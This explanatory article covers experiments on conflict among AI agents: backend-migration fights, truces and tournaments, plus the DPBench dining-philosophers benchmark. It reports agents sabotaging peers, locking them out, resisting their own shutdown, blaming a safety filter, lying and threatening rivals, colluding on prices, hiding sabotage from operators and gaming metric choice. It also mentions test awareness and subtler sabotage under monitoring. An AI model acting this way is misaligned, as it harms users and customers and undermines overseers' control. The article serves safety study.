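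The researchers set up the conflict deliberately and gave the agents extensive control over the server, although Anthropic says that behaviour in real use inspired the test. Conflict also arose by accident among agents solving mathematics problems, according to a passage from Anthropic's documentation for its model Mythos 5 that a reader quoted on Hacker News. Because of a faulty set-up, some of the agents shared a directory, files and a limit on requests to an outside service. Many shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some blamed the shutdowns on an unrelated safety filter. Anthropic observed this only once, but the agents had no conflicting instructions, so sharing resources was enough to cause the conflict.

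Training affects how aggressively an agent pursues its instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and does so somewhat more often than the earlier Opus 4.8. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson expects that more aggressive reinforcement learning could make agents overeager. Small mistakes in their instructions could then cause conflict even between agents that are supposed to cooperate.

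Anderson's example is Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. After Anthropic trained Claude for business tasks and to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the simulation. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. But training agents to always give way would make them easy to exploit.

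### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. The table's last column adds what each outcome would mean for three users who each wanted their own language.

| Outcome | What the agents do | What the users get |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out | One migration can go ahead |
| Passivity | All but one agent stop taking part | One migration can go ahead |
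| Truce | All the agents agree to stand down or to settle some other way | It depends on the terms |
| Not settled | The agents reach none of these outcomes within four hours | No migration is secure |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Anthropic attributes the older models' escalation to repeatedly failing to consider the other agents' goals.

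In many of the truces, agents left apologies in shared files or in notes on code changes. They removed their sabotage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not. Unlike the two agents that bargained over grid equipment, these agents were given no procedure for negotiating.

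The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. On a live system, customers could have lost service or data during the lockout. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

One Mythos Preview agent's reasoning shows how using force can seem responsible. The agent noted that locking the others out would be very aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but it weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the backend unusable. A quick lockout may do less damage if those are the only two options, but pausing all three migrations until a person decides would avoid both the lockout and the fight.

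### A tournament with a likely winner

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a tournament, comparing how well the application performed in each language and letting the winner keep the backend. In the run that Anthropic describes, the Rust agent suggested an objective, verifiable test after working out that Rust would probably win. In its reasoning, the agent called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, gave up the backend and abandoned their users' instructions.

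Like the coin toss between Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents, the tournament ended the fight because the losers accepted the result. But a fair coin gives every agent the same odds, while the odds in a tournament depend on what the agents decide to measure. Suppose the Rust version handles the most requests per second, the Go version takes the least time to build, and TypeScript is the only one of the three that the company's staff know. Each agent could then propose an objective test that it would win. Choosing between the tests requires knowing why the users wanted to leave Python, which the agents can't learn from a benchmark.

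Suppose each user values a backend in the language they asked for at 10, the existing Python backend at 2, a backend in either of the other new languages at 0, and an unusable backend at −5. Rust has an 80% chance of winning the tournament, and the other two new languages have 10% each. The table shows each user's expected value.

| Outcome | Rust user | Go user | TypeScript user |
|---|---|---|---|
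| Endless fight | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Python backend stays | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Draw with equal odds | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Tournament | 8 | 1 | 1 |

All three users would prefer the tournament to an endless fight. But the Go and TypeScript users would do better still if everyone stopped and left the Python backend alone, so they would refuse the tournament and might propose an equal draw instead. The result depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if no deal is reached. An agent that expects the fight to continue may accept terms that its user would reject, because the user can call the agents off.

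The tournament looks much better if the users mainly want to get rid of Python. If either of the other new languages were worth 8 to each user instead of 0, the Go user could expect 8.2 from the tournament, compared with 2 from leaving things as they are. The agents could not tell which values were right without asking.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because the right to decide whether the work was acceptable passed from the users to the agents. For the Go and TypeScript users, the tournament had the same result as a lockout. It did prevent further sabotage of the backend and produce a comparison the users might have found useful. The agents could have kept those benefits by saving all three versions and presenting the results as a recommendation.

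An agreement between agents can also benefit their owners at someone else's expense. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. This avoided a price war, but customers would have paid more as a result.

### When to stop and ask a person

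Anthropic argues that a model should sometimes stop following an instruction and clarify what the user wants. A request for new shoes implies a size and a budget, even if the user mentions neither. A request to migrate a backend presumably also implies that the user doesn't want the agent to sabotage colleagues' work.

Asking has a cost as well. If a question costs *c*, a mistake costs *L* and the chance of a mistake is *p*, an agent should ask when

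$$pL>c.$$

If a question takes ten minutes of someone's time and undoing an unwanted migration takes four hours, asking is worthwhile once the chance of a mistake exceeds 10/240, or about 4%. An agent that has twice found its own version replaced by another should estimate a much higher chance than that. Mistakenly locking someone out of a live system does more harm than an unwanted migration, so even a slight doubt justifies asking first.

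Answering agents' questions becomes harder when there are many agents. If one person supervises 100 agents and each asks a ten-minute question every hour, answering an hour's questions would take almost 17 hours. Agents therefore need to ask only when they see signs of serious trouble. The commentary on the truce suggests three: conflicting instructions, repeated overwriting of work and doubt about what would count as a finished task.

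An agent may also lose by stopping on its own. If the Go agent pauses to ask while the Rust agent carries on, the Rust version may be in place before anyone answers. Anthropic calls this outcome passivity, and it favors the least cautious agent. A pause is fair only if it applies to every agent that can change the backend. The question also has to go to someone with authority over the backend, since the Go user can't cancel the Rust user's request.

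For this reason, the commentary calls for stopping rules that the agents cannot negotiate, limits on their permissions and use of resources, and an independent check of the finished work. Several of the vendors in TechRadar also recommend giving agents only the access they need and requiring human approval for sensitive actions. They sell security products and services, so they have an interest in the advice, but it fits the experiment, where the agents could not have locked anyone out without the power to remove each other's access. They could still have kept replacing each other's versions as long as each had permission to install its own.

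Putting one agent in charge does not help if that agent has no real power. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, one version of the instructions named an agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and the games were bad under every version of the instructions. According to the commentary on the experiment, the chief executive could not cancel work or control a budget. An arbiter with real control over the backend might do better, but the experiment did not include one.

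A developer might instead have another model watch the agents and penalise sabotage in training. Anderson warns that this does not solve the problem if sabotage still earns a high reward, because the agents may learn to do it more subtly.

Krell told TechRadar that the agents had not reported their malicious actions to their operators. Anthropic reports that in many of the truces the agents did document the conflict and ask for help, but often only after the sabotage, when a person could no longer prevent it.

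### Three copies of the same model

The experiment is good evidence that agents can escalate a conflict between instructions into sabotage, since every model Anthropic tested did so. It can't show how often this happens in practice. The researchers made sure that the instructions conflicted and that the agents had the means to fight, and these conditions rarely occur together in an ordinary workplace.

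All the agents in a run were also copies of one model, which may make a truce easier or harder to reach. A copy can probably guess how another copy will respond to an apology. A truce between three copies of Mythos 5 is therefore weak evidence about how Mythos 5 would interact with another company's model, as the experiments by Stastny and colleagues suggest.

Copies of the same model tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could communicate all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude.

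The reason Mythos 5 makes peace so often is also unclear. An outside reader who shared the results on LessWrong as *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* could not tell whether the truces emerged on their own or Anthropic had trained for cooperation. If specific training is the cause, the behavior might not extend to conflicts unlike the training examples.

The model may also have suspected it was being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that possibility. When its researchers tried to suppress this awareness in other tests, the model's behaviour did not change dramatically, so suspicion of a test probably doesn't fully explain the truces.

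Finally, Anthropic was studying its own models, and the newest one had the best results on truces. The company also published many unflattering findings, including the lockouts that preceded some of those truces. But according to the commentary on the truce, Anthropic released no formal paper or code with the results, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how the researchers classified the runs.

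### Five agents and five forks

Agents can block each other even when they have the same goal and no reason for suspicion. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with the dining philosophers problem, devised by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both the left and the right fork to eat. If they all pick up the left fork and wait for the right one, nobody ever eats. Computer programs can get stuck in the same way when each holds a file that another needs.

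In *DPBench*, a language model plays each philosopher in the dining philosophers problem. At each step, an agent can reach for its left or right fork, put down what it holds or wait. An agent with two forks eats and then releases both. If two agents reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. All agents have instructions to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's total meals and share them fairly, so this is a coordination problem rather than a goal conflict.

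A run counts as a deadlock as soon as the agents hold all the forks and none has two, even though an agent could still put its fork down. A run also counts as a deadlock if the agents have not all eaten a set number of meals within 30 steps. The table shows the results for five agents that could not communicate.

| Model | Runs of each kind | Deadlocks when all act at once | Deadlocks when agents take turns |
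|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% |
| Random actions | 30 | 13.3% | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, random actions led to fewer deadlocks than any of the models, although the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance because there were so few runs. Agents that reason alike all reach for a fork at the same time, which random agents seldom do. Taking turns solves this because each agent sees what the previous one did. Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked often because its agents held back. They chose to wait in about 36% of their actions, compared with 11% for Gemini, and many runs reached the time limit while they waited.

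All five models are older than the ones in Anthropic's experiment, so newer versions may do better. The effect of changing the rules will probably outlast the ranking. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested most of the changes only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that failed most often.

| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Runs | Deadlocks | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
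| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at times | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| A fixed rule for which fork to take first | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10% | 1.11 |

One round of messages made no significant difference, with 26 deadlocks in 30 runs compared with 27. Llama 4 Maverick went from 23 deadlocks to 28 with one round, though that increase could also be chance. If all five agents announce in a single round that they will take the left fork, they learn that their plans conflict but can't revise them together. With three rounds, one agent can offer to wait and the others can adapt. The agents did what they had announced about 76% of the time, which was reliable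 enough. The extra discussion required four to five times as many model calls.

Letting the agents remember the last three or five steps did not help. They deadlocked in 85% and 90% of runs, respectively. Remembering an earlier deadlock does not let an agent predict what its neighbours will do next.

The drop in the deadlock rate from 90% with five agents to 10% with ten suggests that Gemini's choices varied somewhat. If every agent chose a fork by tossing a coin, the probability that all of them would reach the same way would be 1/16 in a group of five and 1/512 in a group of ten. A larger group would not help agents that behave exactly alike, because ten agents that always reached left would deadlock as surely as five.

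Anthropic asked many agents to manage queues of jobs on a shared system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with automatic requests, about 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The fixed rule in *DPBench* has even-numbered agents take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents take the left. It required the fewest resources of the remedies and produced the most meals for five agents. None of its 20 runs deadlocked, but the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16%, according to Hasan and BusiReddyGari. The rule also divided meals the least equally of any of their tests, with a fairness score of 0.41 out of 1, possibly in part because lower-numbered agents have the advantage when two reach for the same fork. A test with shorter instructions scored a perfect 1 because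 every run deadlocked and no agent ate.

A rule about who goes first works well for the dining philosophers because each one eats and then puts the forks back. The three Claude agents could not take turns this way because the company's backend was to end up in one language. Giving control to the first agent to start work would have prevented the sabotage, but the backend's language would then have depended on which agent happened to start first.
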